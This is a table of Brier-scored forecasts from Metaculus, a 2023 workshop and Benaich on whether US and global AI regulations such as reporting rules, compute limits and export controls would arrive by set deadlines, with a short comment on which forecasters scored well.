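| Forecaster and date | Claim | Jurisdiction and deadline | Probability | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, question of December 2022, final forecast | A member of Congress introduces a bill limiting use of language models | United States, end of 2023 | 0.01 | Did not happen | 0.0001 |
| Metaculus, question of May 2023, forecast at the turn of 2024–25 | Government restricts foreign access to some AI services | United States, end of 2025 | 0.22 | Did not happen (came in June 2026) | 0.05 |
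| Metaculus, same question, October 2025 | The same | United States, end of 2025 | 0.019 | Did not happen (came in June 2026) | 0.0004 |
| Metaculus, question of May 2023, forecast of October 2024 | Licences for training large models | United States or California, end of 2025 | 0.10 | Did not happen | 0.01 |
| Metaculus, question of May 2023, forecast of October 2025 | Limits on the compute a person or company may have | United States, end of 2025 | 0.001 | Did not happen | 0.000001 |
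| Metaculus, forecast of December 2024 | Export controls on some generative AI software | United States, end of 2025 | 0.75 | Cannot be scored | None |
| Aldred, workshop of 2023 | Developers must report large training runs | United States, start of 2026 | 0.15 | Happened | 0.72 |
| Aldred, workshop of 2023 | Limits on compute capacity | United States, start of 2027 | 0.15 | Not yet due | None |
| Aldred, workshop of 2023 | API restrictions and a ban on publishing strong models | United States, start of 2027 | 0.05 | Not yet due | None |
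| Aldred, workshop of 2023 | Chips must carry firmware that tracks their use | United States, start of 2028 | 0.07 | Not yet due | None |
| Benaich, October 2023 | Little global governance beyond voluntary commitments | Worldwide, October 2024 | 0.95 | Happened | 0.0025 |

Nearly all the good scores belong to people who expected no new rule, and most of their probabilities date from shortly before the deadline. Among the surviving 2023 forecasts that gave a probability and whose deadlines have passed, the workshop's reporting forecast was the hardest, and it has the worst score in the table.
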